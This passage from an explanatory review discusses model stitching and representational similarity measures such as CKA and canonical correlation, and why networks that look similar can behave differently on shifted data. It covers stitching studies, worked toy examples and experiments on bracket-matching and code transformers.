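4. Train only the map.
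5. Test the stitched network and compare its accuracy with the receiver's own.

Bansal and colleagues call the increase in error the stitching penalty. If the receiver gets 5% of test images wrong and the stitched network gets 7% wrong, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

The map has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. In an image network, a layer's activations form a grid with a list of numbers at each position, and the map applies the same affine function to each list. With 64 numbers per position on both sides, the map has 64 × 64 weights and 64 constants, or 4,160 adjustable numbers, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained sender into a trained receiver. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the map couldn't learn the task by itself.

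Researchers usually train the map towards one of three targets, each with its own blind spots:

| Training target | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|
| The correct labels | Features that the labels don't require, and whether the receiver gets anything like its usual activations |
| The receiver's outputs | Features that hardly affect those outputs on the training data |
| The receiver's representation | Features with little variance, because they add little to the error |

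Matching the representation, also called direct matching, can be too strict as well as too lenient. It is too strict when it penalises a sender for lacking features that the receiver never uses. For an affine map, ordinary least squares gives the best direct match without iterative training. This avoids randomness in training the map, which Klabunde and colleagues point out makes the results less stable.

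### The evidence for similar representations

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the stitching layer to test whether different networks capture the same visual information. The stitched networks were often nearly as accurate as the originals. Some early layers from a network trained to recognise places even worked in a network trained to recognise objects.

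Bansal and colleagues extended the idea beyond networks with different random starts. They stitched networks trained on separate sets of images, again with little loss in performance. They also stitched senders trained on ImageNet photographs without labels into a receiver trained with labels, which increased error by at most 5%. Early layers were particularly interchangeable. The first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects, or trained with half of its labels replaced at random, worked about as well in a normal CIFAR-10 network as that network's own first half. A sender trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000.

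In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues independently found much the same for three types of image network. With a map trained on the receiver's outputs, even their worst joins kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching often worked well too, but accuracy collapsed at several layers.

Two of their other experiments are more informative about small features. In one, they stitched a network to itself and trained the map to make the CKA score as low as possible while preserving accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed even though the score fell below 0.7, compared with an average of about 0.92 between separately trained ResNets. The later layers must therefore tolerate large changes in the activations they receive, as long as certain aspects of them stay the same.

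In the other experiment, the map could pass on only 4, 8 or 16 directions. One version kept the directions that best reproduced the variance in the receiver's representation, and the other used the receiver's outputs to learn which directions to keep. The second version was more accurate for the same number of directions. So even on familiar data, the directions most useful to the receiver are not simply the ones with the most variance.

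Stitching ignores features that are irrelevant to the labels on the data used for stitching, which Bansal and colleagues see as an advantage. If we add 1,000 units of random noise to a representation, CKA falls, but a stitching map can discard the noise. The map would also discard a tail feature that makes no difference on the stitching data but decides the answer after a shift.

### Stitching layers that do different jobs

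In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found the first clear sign that successful stitching might not mean similarity. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every ordered pair at every combination of layers. A late sender layer worked at almost any earlier point in the receiver, even though early and late layers should do very different jobs. They had expected each sender layer to work only near the corresponding point in the receiver.

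Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. The sender's late layers might keep most of the information in the image, or at least enough to identify its class. Alternatively, the map might produce activations that the receiver would never normally compute but that still lead to the right label. They tested the second explanation by measuring how far the map's output was from the receiver's usual activations. The outputs of maps trained on labels were usually further away than those of maps trained to match activations, but not by enough to settle the question.

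*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) gives much stronger evidence of unusual activations. For several layers of each receiver, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector to tell normal activations from those caused by unrelated images. When the map had been trained on labels, the detector could usually tell the map's output from normal activations almost perfectly. This sometimes happened even when they joined a layer to itself and began training with a map that left the activations unchanged. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to the corresponding layer of another network, which is where much of the original evidence for stitching comes from.

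They also put stitching through Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, and through an easier version in which each layer only has to be most similar to itself. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer:

| Method | ResNet-18, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet-18, another copy | Transformer, another copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
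| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Part of the failure in the first row may be a ceiling effect. If many layers give nearly the receiver's full accuracy, tiny differences determine which one ranks first. But that is also a reason not to measure similarity by accuracy.

Balogh and Jelasity also repeated Ding and colleagues' test of deleting small principal components, this time on image networks. The accuracy of directly matched stitched networks tracked the loss of probe accuracy more closely than CKA did in all six combinations of network and data, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. Running the receiver's later layers therefore seems to detect some small but useful components that CKA misses, provided that the map hasn't learned to compensate for their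 absence.

### Colour and shape

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested whether stitching can distinguish networks that use different features to solve the same task. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the main data set, colour and digit always matched, so every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. To control what each network learned, they trained them on altered versions of the data:

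- The shape network saw digits on random backgrounds and learned to name the digit.
- The colour network saw the same kind of images but learned to name the colour.
- Another colour network saw plain coloured backgrounds with no digits at all.

All of these networks could classify the main data set well. If the colours no longer matched the digits, though, the shape network would still recognise the digits, while the colour networks would do no better than chance.

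The researchers stitched each colour network into the shape network and trained and tested the map on the main data set. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone. By the usual standard, the colour and shape networks were fully compatible.

When two cues always occur together, the map can turn the sender's activations for "red" into whatever activations the receiver associates with "0". The stitched network's accuracy then shows only that the sender represents at least one cue that predicts the label. Colour and shape are the main features their respective networks learned, not tail features. If stitching can miss a difference that large, it can also miss one in the tail. But this also weakens some of the evidence for the proposed explanation, because two networks that stitch together well don't necessarily share even their dominant features.

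A more realistic version gave a similar result in one direction. Image networks trained in the usual way rely heavily on texture, so Smith and colleagues used one as the sender. The receiver had learned from photographs repainted so that it could use shape but not texture to classify them. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the receiver alone was 60.2% accurate, while the stitched network scored between 61.5% and 74.3% at the four latest joins. With the roles reversed, the best result was 49.2%, well below the texture network's own 76.1%. The shape network was less accurate to begin with, which may explain this failure better than the features it uses.

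Smith and colleagues also question whether a gain in accuracy shows that the sender has the better representation. The colour network raised the shape network's accuracy, but at some layers the shape network also raised the colour network's, and they can't both have the better representation.

### Stitching noise into a digit classifier

The images in the main data set still contained digits, so the colour networks might have passed on some information about shape, even though their task didn't require it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary grey digits, which had 99.0% accuracy, and stitched a colour network into it using only plain coloured squares. The map learned to assign each colour to one of the receiver's ten outputs, and the stitched network scored 100% at every layer.

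They then replaced the sender with artificial "activations", scattering 6,000 around each of ten random points that stood for the ten classes. The map could connect these clusters of noise to the shape network with no loss of accuracy. For a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy was at least 96.6% at the four latest joins but below 5% at the two earliest. When they made the digit clusters overlap more by spreading them out, accuracy fell.

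The explanation is mostly geometric. An affine map can send the three corners of a triangle to any three points, and with enough dimensions it can send ten cluster centres to any ten points. So if the sender separates the classes into tight clusters, the map can move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired label. Later layers of a classifier tend to form such clusters, which may be why they are easy to stitch. Bansal and colleagues' check with an untrained sender could not have revealed this problem, because an untrained sender doesn't form these clusters.

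In the clearest example, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit-recognition network to itself, but trained the map connecting the two halves with every label moved up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. The stitched network learned the shifted labels well, especially when stitched at later layers. Both halves came from the same network, yet the stitched version gave different answers from the original.

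These experiments show that the map can connect a receiver to almost any well-separated set of classes. They are weaker evidence against the usual use of stitching, because they trained the map on a new task. Nothing in either network's training linked red with 0, and the map learned that link from the new labels. In the colour and shape experiment, by contrast, both networks could already solve the task used to train the map, and the comparison still failed to distinguish them.

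### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Direct matching doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) added a coloured pixel to each CIFAR-10 image, with a different colour for each class. A network trained on these images relied on the pixel so heavily that it did little better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10. They stitched this network into a normal CIFAR-10 network, which performed about equally well with or without the pixels. In the deeper layers, the two networks looked highly similar whether they trained the map on labels, on the receiver's outputs or by direct matching.

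Their solution is to change the images used to train the map:

1. Take a training image, such as a cat with its coloured pixel, and record the sender's activations at the join.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it until the sender produces almost the same activations.
3. Give the artificial image to the complete receiver and record its response.
4. Train the map so that the stitched network gives that response to the artificial image.
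5. Test the stitched network on normal images and measure how closely its outputs match the receiver's.

If the sender relies on the pixel, the artificial image needs the right pixel but doesn't need to contain anything like a cat. The receiver, which relies on the cat itself, may respond differently to this image than to a real cat. But the sender's activations are almost the same for both, so the stitched network learns to give this wrong response to real cats too and no longer matches the receiver's output. If both networks rely on the same features, the receiver should classify the artificial image as a cat, and the stitched network should still match it.

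With this method, agreement between the stitched network and the receiver quickly fell to chance for the pixel network. As a control, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained the map on the artificial images with the original labels, so the receiver's response to those images played no part in training. The pixel network again looked similar. The drop therefore seems to come from a real difference between the networks and not just from the strange images.

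The method also found differences between ordinary networks. Agreement fell least when a network was stitched to itself, more when it was stitched to a copy trained from a different seed, and most when it was stitched to a network first trained without labels. This supports the claim that copies with different seeds differ in ways that standard stitching misses. It is less clear whether those differences matter, because the artificial images look nothing like photographs, and two networks could disagree about them but agree on every photograph they are likely to be given. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes, were more similar to one another than ordinary networks were.

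Standard stitching can also add a shortcut that neither network has. In another experiment, Athanasiadis and colleagues used two networks that had never seen the coloured pixels, but trained the map on images that included them. The stitched network's agreement with the receiver dropped when they swapped the pixel patterns between classes, so the map must have learned to use the pixels. Training the map on the artificial images greatly reduced this effect.

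### What a good match guarantees

Features can match closely at the join but still differ at the output. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a slightly more powerful map, with two layers, to stitch DINOv2, trained on images alone, to SigLIP2, trained on images with text. Training the map to match features at the join made the error there very small, but the final features were still much further apart, particularly when the join was early. Mai and colleagues suggest that the receiver's frozen layers amplify the mismatch. Training the map to match the receiver's final features instead reduced the difference.

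A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. When Mai and colleagues joined DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at layer 2, accuracy on a satellite image task was 25.1% with a map trained on labels and 51.4% with one trained on final features. The networks were the same in both cases, so the lower accuracy mostly reflects the difficulty of training the map. Balogh and Jelasity argue that training on labels can still provide evidence that two representations are incompatible.

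At later layers, the stitched network often did better than either original. To check whether the map alone explained this, the researchers inserted the same kind of map into each original network on its own. The stitched network still did better. The researchers conclude that the two networks have complementary strengths. If so, very successful stitching can be a sign that the networks differ.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove how far a mismatch at the join can increase the stitched network's error. Their bound for a linear map is equivalent to

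stitched error ≤ (√E + K√D)².

E is the receiver's own mean squared error. D is the mean squared distance between the receiver's representation and the best linear prediction of it from the sender's representation. K limits how much the receiver's later layers can magnify a difference, so two sets of activations that are 1 apart produce outputs at most K apart.

On any input, the stitched output differs from the receiver's output by at most K times the mismatch at the join, so the typical (root mean square) difference is at most K√D. The receiver's output differs from the correct answer by √E on the same measure, so the stitched output's error is at most K√D + √E. Squaring this sum gives the bound.

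Suppose E is 0.04 and D is 0.0001. If K is 5, the stitched error is at most (0.2 + 0.05)², or 0.0625. If K is 100, the bound rises to 1.44, which is too high to be useful. A small mismatch is therefore reassuring only if the later layers don't magnify it much.

D is linked to kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA. To calculate D, we take the variance of each component in the receiver's representation, multiply it by the fraction of it that the sender can't predict, and add up the results. Good alignment in this sense makes D small, so it guarantees good stitching if K is moderate. But networks can stitch well without being well aligned, as the colour and shape networks show.

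Stitching at the last layer is even weaker evidence of similarity. Often only a linear readout remains of the receiver, and a linear map followed by a linear readout is another linear readout. Insulla and colleagues show that the best stitched network then has the same error as the best network built on the sender's representation. That error measures how well the sender's features suit the task, not whether the receiver has similar features.

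The bound also doesn't cover data from another distribution, because E and D are averages over one set of data. Suppose the sender lacks one of the receiver's features, which has a variance of 0.0001 on familiar data but 1 after a shift. D then rises from 0.0001 to at least 1. With K at 5 and E unchanged, the bound rises from 0.0625 to at least 27. The stitched network might still do well, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it.

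None of these stitching studies trained a map on familiar data and then tested the stitched network on a natural shift, such as images from a new hospital. Swapping the coloured pixels came closest, but that shift was artificial and the shortcut was in the map. Athanasiadis and colleagues also stitched networks using adversarial examples, but they trained and tested each map on the same kind of input.

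A direct test could use two copies of BERT that do equally well on familiar sentences but differ on HANS. If the stitched network makes the same mistakes on HANS as the copy that supplied its early layers, the important difference is probably in the representation at the join. If it makes the same mistakes as the copy that supplied its later layers, the difference is more likely in those layers. The map between the two halves could also introduce mistakes, so the researchers would need to stitch each copy to itself for comparison.

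## Can one pair of models show all three results at once?

Yes, two models with two units each are enough. Suppose both models estimate an animal's weight from a photograph. The true weight, z, is measured from the average and scaled to have a variance of 1. Each model has one unit that outputs z exactly. Model A's other unit outputs a, the photograph's haziness, and model B's outputs b, the photograph's brightness. Haziness and brightness are unrelated to weight and to each other, and each has a variance of only 0.01 in the training photographs.

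Model A represents a photograph as (z, a) and outputs z + a. Model B represents it as (z, b) and outputs z + b. An ideal readout would ignore haze and brightness, but their weights of 1 could remain from random initialization because training changes the weights on low-variance features very slowly.

Each model has a mean squared error of 0.01, so both are very accurate. Their similarity depends on the score:

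| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 / (1² + 0.01²) | 0.9999 |
| Normalised Bures similarity | 1 / (1 + 0.01) | 0.990 |
| Angular Procrustes, as rescaled by Cloos and colleagues | 1 − (2/π) × arccos(0.990) | 0.91 |
| Mean canonical correlation | (1 + 0) / 2 | 0.5 |

To stitch A to B, we use least squares to predict B's representation from A's. This predicts z exactly. Neither z nor a helps predict b, so the best prediction of b is its average, 0. The map therefore passes (z, 0) to B's readout, which outputs z. The stitched model has an error of 0, better than either original, and the same happens when we stitch B to A. Training the map on the true weights or on B's outputs would also give a stitched model that outputs z.

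Now suppose the models receive photographs from the coast, where haze and brightness each have a variance of 4. Each model's error rises from 0.01 to 4, and the mean squared difference between their outputs rises from 0.02 to 8. The stitched model still has an error of 0, so it doesn't reproduce B. The mean squared difference between its outputs and B's is now 4.

The results are easier to compare with the earlier experiments if the models only predict whether an animal is heavier than average. If z, a and b are normally distributed, each model classifies 96.8% of the training photographs correctly, and the two disagree on 4.5%. On the coast, each classifies 64.8% correctly, and they disagree on 43.6%. In the HANS experiment, the copies also differed in accuracy. The same would happen here if only haze became more variable on the coast. A's error would rise to 4, while B's would stay at 0.01.

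The stitching result doesn't require unlimited data. With 1,000 training photographs, a and b would be slightly correlated by chance, and the map would typically give haze a weight of about 0.03 instead of 0. On the coast, this would add only about 0.004 to the stitched model's error.

So one pair of models can show high similarity, successful stitching and different behaviour at once. Because all the numbers in the example are invented, it does not show whether this happens in trained networks.

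### Features that match until the data change

Suppose instead that haze and brightness are equal in every training photograph, so that a = b. The two models then have identical representations and outputs on the training data, so every similarity score is at its maximum, however it weights the components. On the coast, haze and brightness vary independently, each again with a variance of 4, so each model has an error of 4 and their disagreement is 8.

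Measuring the models' activations or outputs on the training photographs could not have revealed this difference. Researchers would have to examine the weights or try other inputs. The artificial images that Athanasiadis and colleagues used for stitching might reveal it, because an image adjusted to match A's activations needs the right haze but not the matching brightness. B would then respond differently to it.

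### The same representation with different readouts

In another version, both models measure haze and have the representation (z, a), but A outputs z + a and B outputs z − a. Each still has an error of 0.01 in training and 4 on the coast, and their disagreement rises from 0.04 to 16. Because their representations are identical for every photograph, comparing them cannot reveal the difference in outputs on any data.

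The result in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that similar representations are similar for every task is about the information available to an ideal readout. It is consistent with this example because an ideal readout would output z for both models, even though their actual readouts do not. By the same definition, the models that measure haze and brightness are also functionally similar for estimating weight, because each representation contains z. The paper shows that successful stitching in both directions tests for this shared information. Stitching does not test whether the models' existing readouts give the same answers.

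Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) construct a similar example with classifiers in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Each classifier represents an input as a point in a plane and has a direction for each of five labels. In one classifier, they rotate the points 45 degrees anticlockwise and the label directions 45 degrees clockwise. The mean canonical correlation is still 1 for both the points and the label directions, but inputs that got label 1 now get label 2, and those that got label 2 now get label 3. Unlike the weight models, these classifiers disagree from the start, so comparing their outputs would reveal the difference.

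### When would a better score help?

The table compares the three pairs of weight models. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the training photographs and the second is for the coast. The stitching map is the least-squares map from A to B.

| | Haze and brightness, unrelated in training | Haze and brightness, identical in training | Haze in both, opposite readout weights |
|---|---|---|---|
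| CKA | 0.9999, 0.06 | 1, 0.06 | 1, 1 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Mean squared disagreement | 0.02, 8 | 0, 8 | 0.04, 16 |
| Whose errors the stitched model makes on the coast | Neither's | A's | B's |

When haze and brightness are unrelated in the training photographs, the models' activations on those photographs differ, but CKA gives the difference almost no weight. This is the only case where a better similarity score would help on those photographs. When haze and brightness are identical in training, researchers need different data, on which even CKA would detect the difference. When only the readouts differ, researchers need to compare the readouts or the outputs.

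The difference may also be harmless. If both readouts gave haze and brightness a weight of 0, the mean canonical correlation would still be 0.5, but the models would agree on every photograph.

The last row also shows a limit of the proposed HANS test with two stitched copies of BERT. The map might remove the features responsible for each copy's mistakes. The stitched model would then make neither copy's mistakes, and the test wouldn't show where the copies differ.

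### How far representation and function can separate

Braun, Grant and Saxe analyse this separation more generally in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They study linear networks with two layers of weights, so the output is W₂W₁x for an input x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation but leaves every output the same.

In the original pair of weight models, for example, rescaling haze and brightness in this way could raise their training variance to 1. CKA would then fall from 0.9999 to 0.5, but no output would change. A high CKA score therefore depends partly on how each network scales its features.

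Braun and colleagues derive equations for all the weights that minimise the training error. They divide input directions into those the task requires, those that vary in training but are irrelevant to the task, and those that never vary in training. The training data do not constrain the last group.

If haze and brightness are identical in training, the difference between them is a direction that the training data do not constrain. A model that outputs z + c(a − b) then has no training error for any value of c, but its error on the coast is 8c². Among networks that fit the training data as well as possible, the error on a second data set depends only on such unconstrained directions, so hidden activity on the training data gives no information about that error.

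Other pressures during training can restrict these choices, and Braun and colleagues calculate the effects of two kinds of noise:

- **Noise in the inputs** makes every direction vary a little. In the example, it adds an error proportional to c², so the best choice is c = 0. All the linear networks that minimise the error under this noise compute the same function, even on unfamiliar data, but their hidden representations can still differ.
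- **Noise in the weights** favours small activations and small readout weights. It fixes the pattern of similarities among the training inputs but leaves directions that never vary unconstrained.

Making the models robust to noise in their weights could make some hidden differences between them show up in their representations. Suppose each weight model kept its training outputs but became as robust as possible to this noise. It has only one output, so it would need only one hidden direction, proportional to that output. CKA would then equal the squared correlation between the two models' outputs. For the models with opposite readout weights, CKA would fall from 1 to 0.96.

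Braun and colleagues also trained eight ReLU networks on handwritten digits, starting from small random weights, then altered them in ways that preserved their outputs. Noise in the inputs harmed only the networks with extra weights on unobserved input directions. Noise in the weights harmed the networks with rescaled, duplicated or unused units, but not those with the extra input weights, as the linear analysis predicts.

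This suggests that separately trained networks may have similar representations because training favours small weights or robust solutions, not just because the networks compute the same function. In simulations of linear networks, how well one network's representation predicted another's depended mainly on the kind of solution each network used, and less on whether they computed the same function.

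### Nearly equal outputs from different representations

Good performance doesn't guarantee similar representations either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of models that includes many classifiers and language models. Each model turns an input into a vector and has a vector for each label. The dot product of the input's vector and a label's vector is that label's logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities.

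Earlier work on identifiability concerns when a model's outputs determine its representation. If two models in this family give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map, provided the vectors span the whole space. But Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee nearly equivalent representations.

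Here the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the models' probabilities. It averages the difference in log probability over the labels, weighted by the probability one of the models gives each label, so labels with a low probability under that model count for very little. Suppose one model gives a photograph of a cat a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing a spaceship, and another gives it one in a million. If cat and spaceship are the only labels, the KL divergence weighted by the first model's probabilities is only about 0.006, although the two probabilities for the spaceship differ by a factor of a thousand.

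The proof uses two models whose label vectors point in the same set of directions, but the models assign labels to those directions in a different order. In both models, each input's vector is closest in direction to its own label's vector. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more certain of the same answer without changing how the input vectors are arranged. In one numerical example, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

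In this construction, even the largest features can differ between networks that perform equally well, so the claim that networks share their dominant features needs evidence from real networks.

The later paper replaces KL divergence with the mean squared difference between the models' logits. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this does limit how different the representations can be:

Σ(1 − ρᵢ²)μᵢ ≤ mean squared logit difference

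Here ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the canonical correlations, from highest to lowest, and μ₁, μ₂, … are the variances of one model's logits along their principal components, from largest to smallest (assuming the logits average zero). For haze and brightness, suppose the models used the same readout to turn their two units into logits with variances of 1 and 0.01. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so the left side is 0.01, while the mean squared logit difference is 0.02. Under the inequality, the small components can be completely unrelated, but a complete mismatch in the component with variance 1 would require a mean squared logit difference of at least 1.

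KL divergence can provide a similar guarantee if no label's probability falls below some minimum, but the guarantee is very weak. With a minimum of 0.001, a KL divergence of 0.0001 still allows a mean squared logit difference of up to about 19.

The 2025 paper gives some evidence of such differences in trained networks. It compares two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network's representation, and between cars and horses in the other's. The mean canonical correlation between the representations was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the networks' outputs was about 1.1, so the outputs were not nearly equal, whereas the theorem concerns outputs that are. The final representation also had only two dimensions, which crowds the ten classes together. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks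 had more similar outputs and representations.

The 2026 paper reports a larger loss of information in distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The task was to recognise 33 kinds of bird, and the researchers also tested whether a linear readout could identify attributes such as crest colour:

| Network | Bird accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
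|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained to minimise KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained to minimise absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL divergence recognised birds slightly better than its teacher but lost almost all the linearly readable information about their attributes, which guessing would identify about 3% of the time. This is not a clean example of the theorem, because the student trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. It also differs from comparing two networks trained in the same way from different seeds, because the teacher had learned the attributes from explicit labels, while the students learned only from its outputs for the birds.

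## Do low-variance features decide behaviour on unfamiliar data?

Low-variance features can affect behaviour on unfamiliar data, but nobody has shown that they explain why separately trained networks disagree. In small networks trained on nested brackets, deleting the low-variance part of a layer changed many predictions on difficult inputs and few on easy ones. In other networks, deleting the low-variance part made little difference or improved accuracy on unfamiliar data.

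### How large a small feature has to become

A feature's effect on a linear readout is its value multiplied by its weight. Suppose a dominant feature contributes +1 or −1 to the output, as ground colour did in the invented cow network. A tail feature with values of +0.1 or −0.1 and a weight of 1 contributes only ±0.1, so it never changes the answer on the training data. If a shift makes the tail feature 20 times larger, it contributes ±2 and determines the answer whenever the two features conflict. With a weight of 0.01, the tail feature would have to grow more than 1,000 times larger to have that effect.

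A low-variance feature therefore matters only if its weight multiplied by its size after the shift is comparable to the contribution of the dominant features. The muzzle signal in the cow network met this condition even in training, because its weight was 30 times that of ground colour.

Most low-variance directions probably don't decide behaviour on unfamiliar data. Suppose 400 unrelated noise directions each contribute about 0.001 to the output. Because their contributions partly cancel, their total is typically only √400 × 0.001, or 0.02. If each contribution grows tenfold, the total is typically 0.2. They would outweigh a dominant feature only if the shift also gave nearly all their contributions the same sign. The same tenfold growth would then add up to 400 × 0.01, or 4.

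A high-variance feature can have little effect on a network's output. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the direction with the most variance in a classifier's activations lies close to one that raises every label's score equally, which leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for linear models. If the input directions are uncorrelated after the shift, each direction contributes extra error equal to the squared error in its weight times its variance after the shift. In the paper's main example, a few directions have a variance of 1 and many minor ones have a variance proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The correct answer depends only on the high-variance directions.

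Ridge regression keeps all the directions but penalises large weights, while principal component regression discards the low-variance directions before fitting the weights. If those directions disappear after the shift, ridge regression's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If they grow to a variance of 1, its error shrinks no faster than 1/√n, whatever the penalty, while principal component regression's error still shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the error in this second case would be at least 0.01 for ridge regression and about 0.0001 for principal component regression.

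Removing the low-variance directions helps here because they contain only noise. If the correct answer depended on them, removing them would discard part of the signal. So the same operation can make one network more robust and another less robust.

In a nonlinear network, a weight that affects behaviour on unfamiliar data may have no visible effect on the training data. Suppose a later unit outputs zero until a low-variance feature exceeds 1, and the feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 in training. The unit stays at zero during training, so the feature seems to have no effect. If a shift raises the feature to 4, the unit outputs 3. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe two possible results of pushing activations outside their natural range. Some changes have no effect on later layers, while others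 activate hidden pathways and produce previously dormant behaviour.

### A bracket network without its smaller directions

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested what a network loses when only its largest directions remain. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

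The trained networks seemed to do this in two stages. The first layer calculated how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this depth to find the matching bracket. In the second layer, every position has a query vector and a key vector, and a position draws most information from earlier positions whose keys best match its query. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors as follows:

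1. They collected the keys and queries for 1,000 training sequences.
2. They found the directions along which these vectors were largest. The method, singular value decomposition, is close to finding principal components but doesn't require subtracting the mean.
3. They kept the top few of the 32 directions, discarded the rest and ran the network as usual.
4. They checked how often the simplified network made the same prediction as the original.

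With only four directions, the simplified network agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for familiar structures, meaning patterns of opening and closing that occurred in training but with different bracket types. On unfamiliar structures, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Clustering the keys and queries and replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster led to a similar divergence.

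The researchers also tested sequences with deeper nesting than any in training. The original network was about 75% accurate on these. A version with eight directions did worse, particularly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

The simplified network's mistakes suggest that the smaller directions help distinguish individual depths. One of the largest directions indicates whether a position's depth is odd or even. On shorter sequences with unfamiliar structures, the simplified network tended to look at a position too early in the sequence, but an even number of places from the right one. It still distinguished odd depths from even ones but lost some of the finer distinctions between individual depths.

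However, unfamiliar structures, unlike deeper nesting, are not necessarily a distribution shift. So many structures are possible that almost every new sequence from the training source has one the network hasn't seen. When Friedman and colleagues sampled new sequences from that source, the results were nearly identical to those for the longer unfamiliar structures. The familiar structures all came from short sequences of at most 30 symbols. Much of the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar structures may therefore be between easy and hard sequences from the same source.

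A different simplification slightly improved accuracy on deeper nesting, whereas removing directions had the opposite effect. The researchers made each position draw information only from the best-matching earlier position, which changed little on the other tests. The original network sometimes identified the right bracket but also gave too much weight to others. Small contributions that are harmless on familiar data can therefore cause errors on unfamiliar data, although this experiment doesn't link them to low-variance directions.

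These comparisons are all between a network and a simplified version of itself. Two trained networks might both have the finer depth information and agree, or represent it differently but use it equally well. When Friedman and colleagues trained a bracket network from another seed, its errors on deeper nesting followed a similar pattern, and so did those of its simplified version. So the smaller directions mattered in both networks, but there was no sign that they made the two behave very differently.

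### Programming languages the network has not seen

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger, four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one of each network's 16 attention heads (components with their own keys and queries) at a time. When the original network predicted a character correctly, the simplified version agreed with it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP or Go. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification (p ≤ 0.005).

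The gap was larger for closing brackets and words that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and Java keywords, perhaps because nearby characters are enough to predict spaces and keywords. The clearest case was a single head that helps the network copy earlier words. With 16 of its 64 directions left, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java but as low as 61% in the other languages.

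Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap between the original and simplified networks. Programmers use different brackets in different contexts, so the network may not need to track depth precisely. In another experiment, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Simplifying these networks caused no visible gap when a known verb appeared in new combinations, and only a small one when the sequences were longer than in training.

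Language models also need their low-variance directions on familiar text. Salfati and Quemy found this in GPT-2, and Quemy found that six models with up to 7 billion parameters each needed 70% to 90% of the dimensions in their final layer to keep perplexity within 5% of normal.

Individual words differ widely from that average. In GPT-2, about a third of predictions needed no more than eight dimensions, while 39% needed more than 128. Predictions of rare words tended to need the most. Quemy chose these dimensions for their effect on the output, not their variance, but two directions hold 90% of the variance in that layer, so most of the other dimensions must be in the low-variance tail. If so, a shift towards text with more rare words would make the tail more important even if no feature grew.

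### Experiments that remove the tail

Researchers could test this explanation directly by swapping or rescaling the low-variance directions of two networks trained from different seeds, then checking whether the networks' behaviour on shifted data changes accordingly. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Ding and colleagues related similarity scores between separately trained networks to accuracy on HANS, but they didn't change the networks. The nearest experiments remove directions from one network at a time.

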